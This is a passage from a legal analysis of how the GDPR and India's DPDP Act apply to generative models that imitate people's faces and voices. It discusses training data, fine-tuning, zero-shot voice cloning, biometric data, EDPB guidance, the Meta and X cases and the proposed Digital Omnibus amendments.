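# Data protection law and what generative models can do with faces and voices

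## What the law regulates and how models imitate people

Data protection law governs when organisations may collect information about people, what they may use it for, and what those people can demand of them. The best-known example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023. Both laws work best when someone can identify which data relate to which person and each thing a company does with them. That is hard with generative models, which produce new text, pictures or sound after training on very large collections of examples. Ruschemeier (2025), in *Generative AI and data protection*, attributes much of the difficulty to quantity, since nobody can go through billions of items by hand to see whose data they are. Faces and voices add another problem because a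 model can now produce a convincing picture or recording of someone who appears nowhere in its training data.

A hypothetical music teacher in Lyon appears in about thirty photographs on her school's website and local news pages, and a radio station keeps a forty-minute interview with her online. She hears that companies train image and speech generators on this kind of material, and she objects. She may not want anyone to copy her pictures and recordings into a dataset. She may accept the copying but object to a finished model that retains something of her face or voice. Or she may care only that no machine produces a photograph of her in a place she never visited, or a sentence in her voice that she never spoke.

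A developer can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. It could copy all thirty photographs and still have a model that cannot draw her, because thirty is too few. A company could have a model that draws her well and refuse every request that mentions her. And if a developer left out everything of hers, a user with one portrait could still get the model to produce her face.

### How a model comes to depict a particular person

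The oldest way for a model to imitate a person is to learn from many examples. Most recent image generators are diffusion models. In training, the developer adds noise to a captioned photograph and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gets better at using the caption to remove the noise. After billions of pictures, the words of a caption steer what the model generates. If enough of those pictures show the same woman and have her name in the caption, anyone who types her name gets an image of her face.

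Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many pictures of a person an image model needs in its training set to imitate them. They studied Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose training sets, billions of captioned web pictures, were open to inspection. Training new models on different numbers of pictures of one person would have been a cleaner test, but they estimated it would cost about $10 million, so they used the variation already in the data. They chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, some rare in the training set and some common, and counted the pictures of each. They couldn't rely on captions alone, because only about 60% of the pictures whose captions mention a person show that person. They then generated a thousand images of each person, used a face-comparison model to measure how closely the images resembled the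 real face, and looked for the picture count at which resemblance jumped. The jump came at 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities in the version 1 models, and at 369 and 527 in version 2.1.

The exact figures deserve little weight today because they describe models from 2022. The method also assumes that every picture of a person teaches the model equally, which the study's own exceptions contradict. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training pictures but is alone in only six, and the model drew her badly. Searching a dataset for one spelling of a name can also miss pictures. Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172, too few for the model to imitate her, yet it drew her well; another 12,177 turned up under the spelling "Thandie". The order of magnitude is more useful, because it implies that a model of that kind can't imitate someone with thirty photographs online.

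Verma and colleagues measured imitation, in which a model puts a recognisable face in a new picture. This differs from memorisation, in which the weights store a training photograph closely enough that the model can reproduce it.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of pictures of one person, needs far fewer pictures. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers that work alongside them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that about 20 images, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory can be enough. The music teacher's thirty photographs, too few for the first route, are therefore enough for this one. The study found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to depict identifiable people on the model-sharing sites Civitai and Hugging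 Face, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women. The subjects ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. The count excludes variants shared privately.

Speech developers also fine-tune models on individual voices. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), on a family of speech generators from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes light speaker fine-tuning that lets the base model adopt specific voices.

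The newest route, which engineers call zero-shot imitation, needs no training on the person imitated. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) defines it for speech, in typical terms, as generation in someone's voice from a short audio prompt, with no fine-tuning for that speaker. The training of ZONOS3-Mini, a small speech generator from the American company Zyphra, shows why this works. The developers took two clips of the same speaker from one recording, gave the model the first as a reference, and trained it to produce the second from a transcript (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, 2026). They did this across a corpus of 6.1 million hours. This training rewards the model for matching whatever voice the reference contains, and it does not use speakers' names. In a later round, the developers also taught the model to work from a speaker embedding, a string of 192 numbers that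 a separate network computes from a clip to summarise what is distinctive about the voice.

So the teacher's interview does not have to be in those 6.1 million hours. A user who uploads a few seconds of it (three, for Qwen3-TTS) gives the model everything it needs about her.

Image generators imitate faces in much the same way. In the common design that *Adapter Shield* (2025) describes, an encoder, often one built for face recognition, turns a single portrait into a string of numbers, and extra layers feed these to the image generator. In *Diff-PC* (2026), one portrait fixes the face, a second picture fixes the pose and expression, and a text prompt supplies the background. *MYSTIQUE* (2026) uses several photographs of the target and pairs a low-rank add-on with an image model whose own weights stay frozen. People use the same technique to make the celebrity variants on Civitai, but here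 the developers train the add-on to transfer faces in general, so it need not contain anything about the person whose photographs a user later supplies.

### Five stages in the life of a model

Each of these routes uses a person's data at a different time and involves different people, which matters for the law. Ruschemeier separates collecting data, training the model and applying it to particular cases. For faces and voices, it helps to divide the application stage further, because different people control different parts of it.

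1. Collection. Someone copies pictures and recordings from the web into a dataset. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree common guidance, breaks this down in the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July: choosing the sources, extracting the data, cleaning them, then structuring and storing them.
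2. Training. The developer runs the dataset through the model and adjusts the weights.
3. Weights. The finished model exists as a file of numbers. The developer keeps the file on its own servers or publishes it, and once it is public anyone can download, run and alter it.
4. Service. A company runs the weights behind a website or an app, where it can filter requests, block outputs and close accounts.
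5. Use. A person types a name or uploads a sample, receives a picture or a recording, and perhaps publishes it.

Learning from many examples takes place during collection and training, both of which the developer controls. Fine-tuning repeats those two stages on a smaller scale after the weights exist, often on the computer of someone unknown to the developer. In zero-shot imitation, the person's data may first appear when someone uses the model. There may also be no service stage, since a user who has downloaded the weights can run the model without relying on a company.

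### The vocabulary of data protection law

CNPD's *Chapter I*, the Luxembourg regulator's online text of the GDPR's opening articles, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". That person is called the data subject, here the music teacher. The definition is broad and clearly covers faces. The EDPB lists pictures beside names and contact details as data that identify someone directly. Ruschemeier adds that a voice can also count if one can tell whose it is, and that a picture of a real, living person is personal data whether it is genuine or fake. On that view, a deepfake (a generated or altered image or recording that appears to show a real person) is personal data about that person, even if the model used to make it was never trained on their data.

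Processing means practically any operation on personal data, from collecting and storing to altering, publishing and erasing. Every stage in a model's life can therefore involve processing if personal data are present, though it is disputed whether a model's weights contain personal data. The controller is whoever decides why and how the processing happens, and different stages can have different controllers. If one firm scrapes the web and another trains a model on the data, the EDPB considers each responsible, in principle, for its own part. Both the GDPR and India's act exempt individuals who handle data for purely personal or household purposes.

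To process personal data, a controller needs one of the legal grounds listed in the statute, such as consent. AI developers mostly rely on another ground, legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if it is necessary for the controller's purpose and the person's interests do not outweigh that purpose. Each EU country has at least one supervisory authority, a public body that enforces the rules.

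The GDPR also defines biometric data, which result from "specific technical processing" of bodily or behavioural traits that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. It protects some of these data more strictly, along with health data, ethnic origin and other special categories. An ordinary portrait on a school website does not fit the definition. The 192 numbers that ZONOS3-Mini can use seem closer to it, because the network that computes them is a type designed to tell speakers apart. Whether they qualify probably depends on what the controller does with them.

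India's act has equivalents for most of these terms but differs more in its design. If the teacher lived in Pune, she would be a "data principal", and a company that decided how to use her data would be a "data fiduciary". The GDPR applies broadly and leaves much to judgment. Legitimate interest is an open-ended ground, special categories get extra protection, and independent national authorities judge the balance case by case. The Indian act sets firmer rules. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023), the official text, requires a company to have either consent or one of a closed list of "legitimate uses", such as medical emergencies, employment and state benefits, with no general balancing test. The act excludes personal data that the individual has herself made public, and its right to erasure covers only data she volunteered or agreed to have processed. Where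 Europe has many authorities, India has a single Data Protection Board, whose members the central government appoints for two-year terms, though the statute requires it to function independently. The Press Information Bureau, the Indian government's press office, dates the implementing rules to 14 November 2025, but the grounds, the individual's rights and the penalties take effect only in May 2027.

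### Three meanings of "capability"

A capability is anything someone can get a model to do, whether or not its maker intended it. In arguments about faces and voices, the word covers three things that people easily confuse.

One ability of generative models is producing realistic faces or speech in general. Developers build it with data from enormous numbers of people, so no one person's data matters much. ZONOS3-Mini would probably lose little if Zyphra removed one speaker from its 6.1 million hours of training audio.

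A model may also be able to imitate one named person. If the training set includes thousands of captioned photographs of a film star, the weights may already encode this ability, and a user only needs to enter her name. The model probably can't imitate the music teacher until someone fine-tunes it on her pictures or gives it a sample of her face or voice.

The word can also mean a function that a company offers to users, such as a button for uploading a voice clip. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* lists voice cloning as a feature of the family's base models but not of the variants that design new voices from a description. A company that runs its own service can quickly remove such a function without changing the model's underlying skill. If it has published the weights, it cannot remove the function from copies that others run, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that output filters are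 often ineffective once users run a model on their own machines.

This ambiguity matters to regulators. If a company tells a regulator that its model "cannot" imitate private individuals, it might mean that the model produces nothing recognisable when given their names, or only that the company's website has no upload button. Either statement could be true of a model that will copy anyone's voice from a short clip.

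Data protection law gives the teacher, and the authorities that act on her complaint, some control over data, including who may copy her photographs, on what legal ground, for what purpose and for how long. That control might limit what models can do. It might limit their general ability to imitate people, if it restricts the large amount of data developers use to build that ability. It might limit their ability to imitate her in particular, although a user can supply the one sample needed for that. Or it might cover the functions companies offer, including those that affect people who were never in any training set.

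## Whether the GDPR allows training on public faces and voices

Suppose a company scrapes a portrait of the music teacher from her school's website to train an image generator, and another copies her radio interview to train a speech generator. No article of the GDPR specifically addresses either act. Their lawfulness depends on whether the files contain personal data, whether the stricter rules for biometric and other sensitive data apply, whether the company has a legal basis, and what notice and opportunity to object it must give her. Most of the answers come from regulators' guidance and one interim court ruling, so much remains unsettled.

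### Published pictures are still personal data

The portrait and the recording are both personal data, although they have been online for years. In a 2008 case about Finnish tax records, the EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law applies even to files that contain only material the media have already published.

Publication is not consent either. In its scraping guidelines, the EDPB takes the view that people who put their data on an open web page have not thereby agreed to scraping for a particular purpose. The absence of robots.txt, the file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone, does not count as consent. The EDPB doubts that consent can work for web-scale training, since the scraper has no relationship with the people in its data. In any case, the teacher published neither file herself.

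A developer that trains on a dataset somebody else scraped still needs a legal ground for that training. If it tells a contractor what to collect, it is normally the controller of the scraping as well.

### When a face or a voice becomes biometric data

If scraped faces and voices are biometric data in the strict sense, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing them unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not among them. For scraped portraits, a developer would then usually need explicit consent from everyone pictured, which would in practice end training on faces from the web. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves would not cover photographs that a school has posted.

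Under the GDPR, biometric data must result from specific technical processing and allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Article 9's ban covers such data only when the controller processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person", so data can meet the definition without falling under the ban.

A plain photograph does not meet the GDPR's definition of biometric data. Under Recital 51, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication. Copying an image file, resizing it or cropping it to the face extracts no measurements that would single the teacher out. The recital does not mention sound, but the same reasoning should hold for an audio file.

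An embedding is a string of numbers that a network computes from a face or a voice. The developer trains the network to produce similar embeddings for samples from the same person and dissimilar ones for samples from different people. Face recognition works by comparing embeddings, so anyone who has the teacher's embedding and a photograph of a stranger can check whether the stranger is the teacher. It is hard to see how such an embedding could fall outside the definition, since the computation is specific and technical and its result allows identification. ZONOS3-Mini and many face generators can use embeddings like these.

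Whether Article 9 then applies depends on the purpose of the processing, and the law on this is unsettled. On a narrow reading it does not apply, because the developer of a voice generator wants the output to sound like the reference clip and has no interest in whose voice it is. The EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video surveillance similarly treat an advertising system as outside Article 9 if it classifies passers-by by age and gender without creating templates to identify them.

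On a broad reading of Article 9, imitating a voice depends on unique identification, because the numbers representing a voice are useful only to the extent that they distinguish it from everyone else's. Developers also commonly measure an imitation's success with the same kind of network that identifies speakers. The Court of Justice has tended to read Article 9 broadly too, holding in 2022 that it covers information that reveals someone's sexual orientation only indirectly.

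The narrow reading seems closer to the words "for the purpose of", but the broad one is closer to the reason for the rule, since a leaked embedding is just as useful to someone who wants to identify people, even if its maker did not. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines mention deepfakes and use a voice generator as an example, but they leave the question open because they do not address biometric data.

Even on the narrow reading, a developer could breach Article 9 while preparing a dataset, even if training on the result would not breach it. Preparation often means sorting the data by person. A speech developer may need to know which clips come from the same speaker, and the developer of a face generator may want several pictures of one face. In the 2020 guidelines, the EDPB concluded that the purpose of a camera system that recognises returning passers-by is unique identification. A developer that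 uses face or speaker recognition to link the teacher's pictures or clips across a dataset does something very similar, whether or not it ever learns her name. The obvious case of identification is Clearview AI, an American company that turned scraped photographs into a search engine for faces. An image generator is very different from that search engine, but a dataset sorted by face is somewhat closer to it.

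An image generator trained only on captioned pictures does not compute a separate embedding of the teacher. The biometric rules could therefore apply to the finished model only if its weights contain data about her, and whether they do is disputed.

### The legitimate interest test

Where Article 9 doesn't apply, the question is usually whether a developer can rely on legitimate interest. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how this ground applies to AI models. The Irish authority requested it because the national authorities had no common position. The 2026 draft guidelines apply the same analysis to scraping. Both texts consider whether the interest is legitimate, whether the processing is necessary, and whether the interests or rights of the people whose data is used override the developer's interest. Neither text binds a court.

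The requirement of a legitimate interest is usually easy to meet. The interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples are a conversational assistant, fraud detection and better threat detection in computer systems. They do not include image or speech generators, but the list is not exhaustive, and a commercial motive does not rule out a legitimate interest. A developer that has not yet decided what a general-purpose model is for should at least state the objective of developing it.

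Some projects fail this condition because the purpose of the scraping must itself be lawful. On this point, the EDPB's guidelines refer to a joint statement of February 2026 on harmful AI-generated imagery of real people, including non-consensual intimate images. A company that collected portraits to build an app that digitally undresses people would fail this condition, before reaching the others.

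Processing is necessary only if it serves the interest and no less intrusive method would serve it equally well. In the opinion, the EDPB adds that using personal data is unnecessary if a model that involves none could achieve the purpose. Developers of text models can replace names and email addresses with invented ones and lose little, because the names rarely matter to what the model learns. Developers of face generators would lose more by replacing the faces, but they can strip names from captions. Doing so would remove the link between name and face that lets users generate a film star's likeness by typing her name.

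The more ambitious a company's voice imitation, the easier it is to argue that scraping meets the necessity condition. A company that wants software to read aloud in ten voices can hire ten actors, so it hardly needs to scrape recordings. A company that wants to copy any voice from a few seconds of audio needs a very wide range of speakers, and no studio could record 6.1 million hours. Any restraint on the second company has to come from the balancing test.

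In the balancing test, the developer weighs its interest against those of the people in the data, who have an interest in controlling what happens to their data and in speaking online without feeling watched. The EDPB also says that generating deepfakes, in pictures, video or speech, adds to the impact on people and may affect their dignity. A greater impact makes it less likely that the developer can rely on this ground.

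People's reasonable expectations also matter. They are generally more likely to expect reuse of material they made public themselves, and have less reason to expect it if they know the website uses technical barriers against crawlers. In the EDPB's examples, users can expect developers to scrape their uploads if the platform warns them that others may do so, but not if it blocks crawlers and forbids AI training. The EDPB accepts that people may now be aware that third parties collect what is online, but not that they always expect it for every purpose. A mention in a company's privacy policy is not enough to create the expectation. The teacher's position is fairly strong here, because her school posted the photographs, presumably for parents, and she has no dealings with the developer.

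If the balancing test goes against the developer, the developer can try to change the result by adding safeguards beyond those the GDPR already requires. It might leave a reasonable period between collecting the data and using them, so that people have time to act. It might offer an unconditional opt-out, or a list on which people can register before collection begins. Removing duplicates from the training data also helps, because it makes the model less likely to memorise them.

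Two examples in the guidelines show how this applies to different products. In Example 6, an organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest because it collects numerous publicly available voice recordings to develop and market a voice generation tool, and takes no additional measures to protect the training data or limit unlawful or malicious reuse. In Example 7, a developer builds a text generator from freely accessible sources where the people concerned have manifestly made the content public. The developer respects copyright reservations, limits memorisation, restricts problematic outputs by technical or contractual means, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources in a public privacy policy. The EDPB says the balancing test "may generally be considered as met" in that case.

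The two examples differ in their safeguards as well as in the type of data, so they do not settle whether the GDPR would allow a careful company to train on voices. The wording of Example 6 suggests that it might, if the company used safeguards such as checking that the speaker in an uploaded clip has agreed, refusing clips of well-known people, marking outputs as synthetic and closing the accounts of users who abuse the service. A company that publishes its weights can enforce very little of this on other people's machines. On the logic of Example 6, developers of downloadable voice models seem to have the weakest claim to legitimate interest, though the EDPB does not say so.

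Under the balancing test, whether training is lawful can depend on what the model can do. In the opinion, the EDPB suggests that authorities consider whether a developer has limited harmful uses of a generative model, and its first example of a harmful use is creating deepfakes. In the guidelines, it notes that the impact of generative models may change over time, depending on their capability. A developer might therefore lawfully use the teacher's interview to train a system that transcribes speech but not one that copies voices, even though the scraping and storage would be identical.

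This control over capabilities applies only when a developer relies on legitimate interest to process personal data, because otherwise no balancing takes place. A voice company that trains on paid, consenting speakers does not need that legal ground, and its product may copy the teacher's voice from a short clip just as well. Even when a company has scraped its data, only the interests of data subjects count against it, which at the training stage means people in the dataset. The EDPB wants authorities to consider separately the people whose data enter only when the model is in use. If nobody had scraped the teacher's data, she would belong to that group, and her protection would depend on what the service provider or the user must justify when someone uploads her voice.

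### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Even a plain photograph can reveal information in one of the other special categories. The teacher might wear a cross in one picture and sit in a wheelchair in another, and in the interview she might mention an illness or her trade union. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects data in bulk and cannot separate out the sensitive items when it collects them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Taken literally, this would rule out scraping almost any large collection of pictures of people.

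The EDPB finds a possible way out in *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about four people who wanted Google to remove links from the results for their names. The Court held that search engines have no exemption from Article 9, but that the ban binds an operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator's duty arises because it lists a page under someone's name, and it checks the page when that person asks. The EDPB considers that this reasoning can be relevant to training data if four conditions hold:

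1. The processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine.
2. The developer processes special-category data only incidentally and never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible for the developer to assess whether the data include special categories, and therefore to prevent their collection.
4. The developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the dissemination of such data.

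The last condition requires work at every stage. Before collection, the developer must set precise criteria, apply filters and exclude websites that typically contain sensitive data. After collection, it must delete sensitive data as soon as it identifies them, including when someone's request gives a plausible indication that the dataset contains them. While building the model, the developer must test it, make it difficult to extract data from it and filter its outputs. After release, the developer must monitor the outputs and tighten the filters if sensitive data get through. In the longer term, it should also consider machine unlearning, which alters a model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The EDPB insists that the judgment provides no general exemption and that developers must assess each case separately.

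These conditions fit faces badly. A search engine links to pages that exist elsewhere and can remove a link when someone asks. A generator learns from the picture, and the EDPB acknowledges that personal data is hard to delete from a trained model. The similarity is therefore weakest on the point that mattered to the Court, the ability to correct things on request. The condition about uncertainty is also hard to apply to pictures. A developer may not know whether a line of text concerns a person's health, but a wheelchair is visible and software can detect it. To remove such pictures, however, the developer would have to sort people by disability or ethnic origin, which means processing the data it wants to avoid. A developer that deliberately seeks out pictures of people from particular ethnic groups, perhaps so that its generator draws everyone equally well, cannot call the collection incidental.

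If embeddings of the teacher's face fall under Article 9 as biometric data, the developer cannot rely on the reasoning from *GC and Others*, because it computed them deliberately.

### Notice and the right to object

The GDPR normally requires a company that obtains someone's data from elsewhere to tell that person, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns developers not to rely on this exception routinely unless they work in archiving, research or statistics. A developer has to weigh the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not knowing. The developer does this for the dataset as a whole, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place.

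In one example, a developer collects twenty years of posts from social media and discussion forums, without direct identifiers, and does not have to contact anyone individually. In another, the data come from a closed group of 5,000 members and include their full names and email addresses, so the developer should write to each of them. The teacher's case falls between the two. She is one person among millions, but her school prints her name beside her picture and could pass on a message. The developer in the first example also left out pages that directly identify people, and a collection of captioned portraits comes largely from such pages. The exception therefore appears to fit face datasets less well than text, although an authority seems very unlikely to demand millions of letters.

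A developer that uses the exception must still publish the categories of data, its purposes and legal ground, and its sources. If it cannot give a complete list of sources, it must list as many as it can and explain what is missing. The EDPB recommends a searchable list of domains and web addresses with the dates of collection. The teacher could use such a list to find out that a crawler had visited her school's website, but only if she thought to check it.

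If a company relies on legitimate interest to train on a person's face or voice, Article 21 lets her object, once she knows about it, on grounds relating to her particular situation. The company must then stop processing her data unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds that override her interests. If she objects before training, the company can leave her files out. Complying after training is much harder because the model has already learned from them.

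To honour the teacher's objection, the developer also has to find her in its dataset. The GDPR does not oblige a company to identify people just to comply with it, so a developer that cannot tell who is in its dataset may decline requests for access or erasure until the person supplies identifying information. That exemption does not cover the right to object, but the developer still has to find her images. If she can give the web addresses of her thirty photographs, the search is easy. If copies have spread to other sites, the developer would need a picture of her and a face-matching system, and would have to create biometric data about her and everyone it compared her with. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says the right becomes largely theoretical in mass scraping, and points out that most people never expected anyone to train on their data.

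### What courts and regulators have decided about Meta and X

Meta announced in 2024 that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, including photographs, relying on legitimate interest. The Irish Data Protection Commission supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. The commission asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused in June 2024. The commission then requested the EDPB's opinion. When Meta revived the plan in 2025, the commission let it proceed after the company improved its notices, made the objection form easier to use and added safeguards such as filtering.

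On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to grant Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, an injunction to stop Meta's training. The court considered training AI a legitimate purpose and accepted that Meta could not achieve it equally well by less intrusive means, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can anonymise completely and reliably. When weighing Meta's interests against those of users, it counted in Meta's favour that the company would use only public data, which search engines could also find. It also considered that users could avoid the training by making their posts private or by objecting, and that the training data would contain no unique identifiers such as names or email addresses.

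The court also drew on *GC and Others* in interpreting the ban on processing special categories of data. In its view, sensitive data about third parties in other people's posts would trigger the ban only once the person concerned asked for the data to be removed. The EDPB's later guidelines are considerably stricter, requiring developers to filter and delete sensitive data on their own initiative.

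The ruling gives scrapers only limited support. The court decided in urgent proceedings, which allow only a summary assessment. Most of the people affected were Meta's own users, whom it could notify in the app, but a scraper has no such way to reach the teacher. Removing names also protects people less in photographs than in text, because their faces still identify them.

X, Elon Musk's social network, met more resistance. In August 2024 the Irish commission went to the High Court in Dublin over X's use of European users' public posts to train its AI model, Grok. X agreed to suspend its use of posts from the preceding months and later made that commitment permanent, so the court never ruled on the legal ground. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into the training.

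A newer dispute concerns information about people who do not use the product. In November 2026, the Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays reporting by POLITICO. X confirmed that it had suspended this use. On 4 December, the commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several unnamed companies had planned to train on private messages their agents could read, and that it had secured commitments that they would not. It described such training as a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. It also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on special-category data, and reminded people that they can opt out of AI training.

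Those commitments would presumably cover photographs and voice notes in someone's private messages. They would not cover the teacher's portrait and interview, which are public. All of these cases concern companies that train on material from their own platforms or through their own agents, and none deals with a developer that scrapes portraits or recordings from the open web. They also show that the commission prefers to negotiate. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes this approach and its benefits. Negotiated changes arrive faster than formal decisions, but they give companies and courts little reasoning to apply to the next case.

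### The proposal to amend the GDPR for AI

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed settling part of this through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that includes a new GDPR article on AI. Under the article, developing and operating AI could be a legitimate interest, provided the processing is necessary and is not outweighed by the interests or rights of the people whose data are used. Developers would also have to offer an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. A second amendment would allow the processing of sensitive data that remain in training sets or models although the developer does not need them. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* links this amendment to the Commission's wish not to hinder AI development disproportionately.

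The EU's member states, who negotiate in the Council, changed their minds about the AI article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they opposed it in their April 2026 compromise text, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found it still missing in June. The member states restored it as Article 88 bis in the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October, which they announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

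Under that version, which is not yet law, companies may process personal data on the basis of legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*. They must still weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data they use, because this legal ground requires it. Safeguards and the right to object apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Training sets may contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and Parliament expects to have its own position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner,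 KI-Training und Co*, described the camps in Parliament as far apart.

Supporters of the change cite competition. In a statement to the Commission, EAIF (2026) complained that European start-ups face legal uncertainty, inconsistent national enforcement and compliance burdens designed for large enterprises, while the United States and China have made large-scale training easier. One critic, Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer behind the privacy organisation noyb, calls the change a "digital expropriation" in noyb's *AI* (2026) and argues that it mainly benefits the big American companies that already hold the data. He also reads the article as making any processing in the context of AI lawful by default, which is hard to reconcile with Cornelißen's account, in which the balancing is still required. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* raises a milder objection, that a special rule for AI risks creating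 a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. This seems the more serious worry, since authorities and courts carry out the balancing case by case and a presumption could change the outcome of close cases.

The article would probably change little for the company in Example 6. It would confirm that building a voice generator is a legitimate interest, which was rarely the obstacle, but the company would still fail the balancing test.

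The Council's version would give people a weaker right to object than the Commission proposed. The Commission wanted an unconditional right, while the Council refers to the ordinary one under Article 21, which lets a company refuse an objection on compelling grounds. Privacy specialists had doubted that an unconditional right would work for scraped data. IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* argues that an opt-out makes sense when a company trains on its own users' content, but that scraping would require a global database of objectors, and that anyone who forgot to register would lose protection. For faces, such a database would need pictures of everyone who objected.

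The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, criticised the Commission's version of the clause on leftover sensitive data for a different reason: the duty to remove such data would depend on how much effort a developer is prepared to make. The Institute also expected the clause to discourage research on machine unlearning, because authorities would require the technique as soon as it became feasible.

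Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, wrote one of the longest critiques, a 78-page paper that the Swedish law firm Lawgent published in November 2026. Judging by the conclusions listed in Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026), he is more concerned about the definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed narrowing, than about the legitimate interest article. Korff welcomes the withdrawal of that proposal but warns that attempts to revive it continue. He thinks it would fundamentally undermine data protection and conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

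White confirms in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states have kept the definition. They would, however, add an Article 25a on pseudonymised data, which is data with the direct identifiers removed. According to Cornelißen, such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people in it. This probably would not cover a portrait without a name, because a face search may supply the name. A table of speaker embeddings without the recordings is more likely to qualify. A developer that bought such a table and had no clips to compare it with could argue that it held no personal data, and that neither the balancing test nor the teacher's right to object applied. If it passed the table to someone who had the clips, the GDPR would apply again.

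## What India's data protection act leaves out

Under the GDPR, a photograph stays personal data however long it has been online, and the dispute is about whether a developer's interest outweighs the person's. India's DPDP Act, by contrast, excludes some public data entirely and provides no balancing test for the rest. Much therefore depends on whether the act covers a picture or recording, which depends on who published it.

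### The wording of section 3(c)(ii)

Section 3(c)(ii), in the official text on India Code, excludes personal data that the data principal herself, or anyone whom Indian law obliges to publish it, has "made or caused to be made publicly available". The act's example is someone who reveals personal data on social media while blogging her views.

The exclusion applies regardless of who uses the data or why. Once the teacher posts a selfie, the act stops governing its use by her friends, advertisers and AI developers. They don't need her consent and have no duty under the act to keep the picture secure. The GDPR lifts its ban on processing special categories of data when people have manifestly made the data public, but a developer still needs a legal ground to use them. The International Bar Association's *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* draws this contrast and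 concludes that datasets scraped from public web pages or public profiles fall outside the Indian act. That conclusion is too broad, because many public pages carry pictures posted by someone other than the person shown.

"Caused" is harder to apply than "made". NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, points out that the act does not define "caused". It is unclear whether the term requires a direct act or also covers a passive role, and whether the person must have intended publication.

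The act exempts personal data that people have made publicly available themselves, but it does not define "publicly available". A photo on an open Instagram account qualifies and one sent to a family group does not, but a photo shared with 3,000 approved followers might or might not. The act also has no rule for people who later delete what they posted, so it is uncertain whether copies that companies have already scraped come back under the act.

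The act defines "data principal" to include the parents of a child, meaning anyone under eighteen. So if a mother publishes a picture of her daughter, the act, including its requirement of parental consent, no longer seems to apply to that picture. A court might reject this reading because the publisher must be the person "to whom such personal data relates", and that person is the daughter.

The exclusion of public data came late in the drafting. DeepStrat's *India's Privacy Bill (DPDP, 2023)* lists it among the changes from the 2022 draft, which had covered public data and deemed people to have consented to its processing in the public interest. The 2022 draft also let the government approve other fair and reasonable purposes after weighing a company's legitimate interests against the effect on individuals. Parliament enacted neither provision.

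### A selfie, a fan's recording, a press photograph and a court record

India's data protection act does not cover personal data that people make public themselves. If a teacher posts a selfie on an open account, the act does not cover her data in it, but if the photo also shows her sister, who posted nothing, the act still covers the sister's data.

Suppose the teacher sings at a concert and an audience member films her and uploads the video. On an ordinary reading, she did not cause the upload, because the fan chose to publish it, so the act still protects her voice and face in the video. A company could argue that anyone who performs in front of raised phones causes the recordings that follow. That reading would leave little of the limit, since most people in pictures on the web chose to be where the camera was. If she had asked the fan to post the video, "caused" would fit. It also fits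 her radio interview rather well, because she gave it knowing that the station would broadcast it. A speech developer in India could probably use that recording without the act applying at all, whereas the developer in the French version of her case needs a legal ground.

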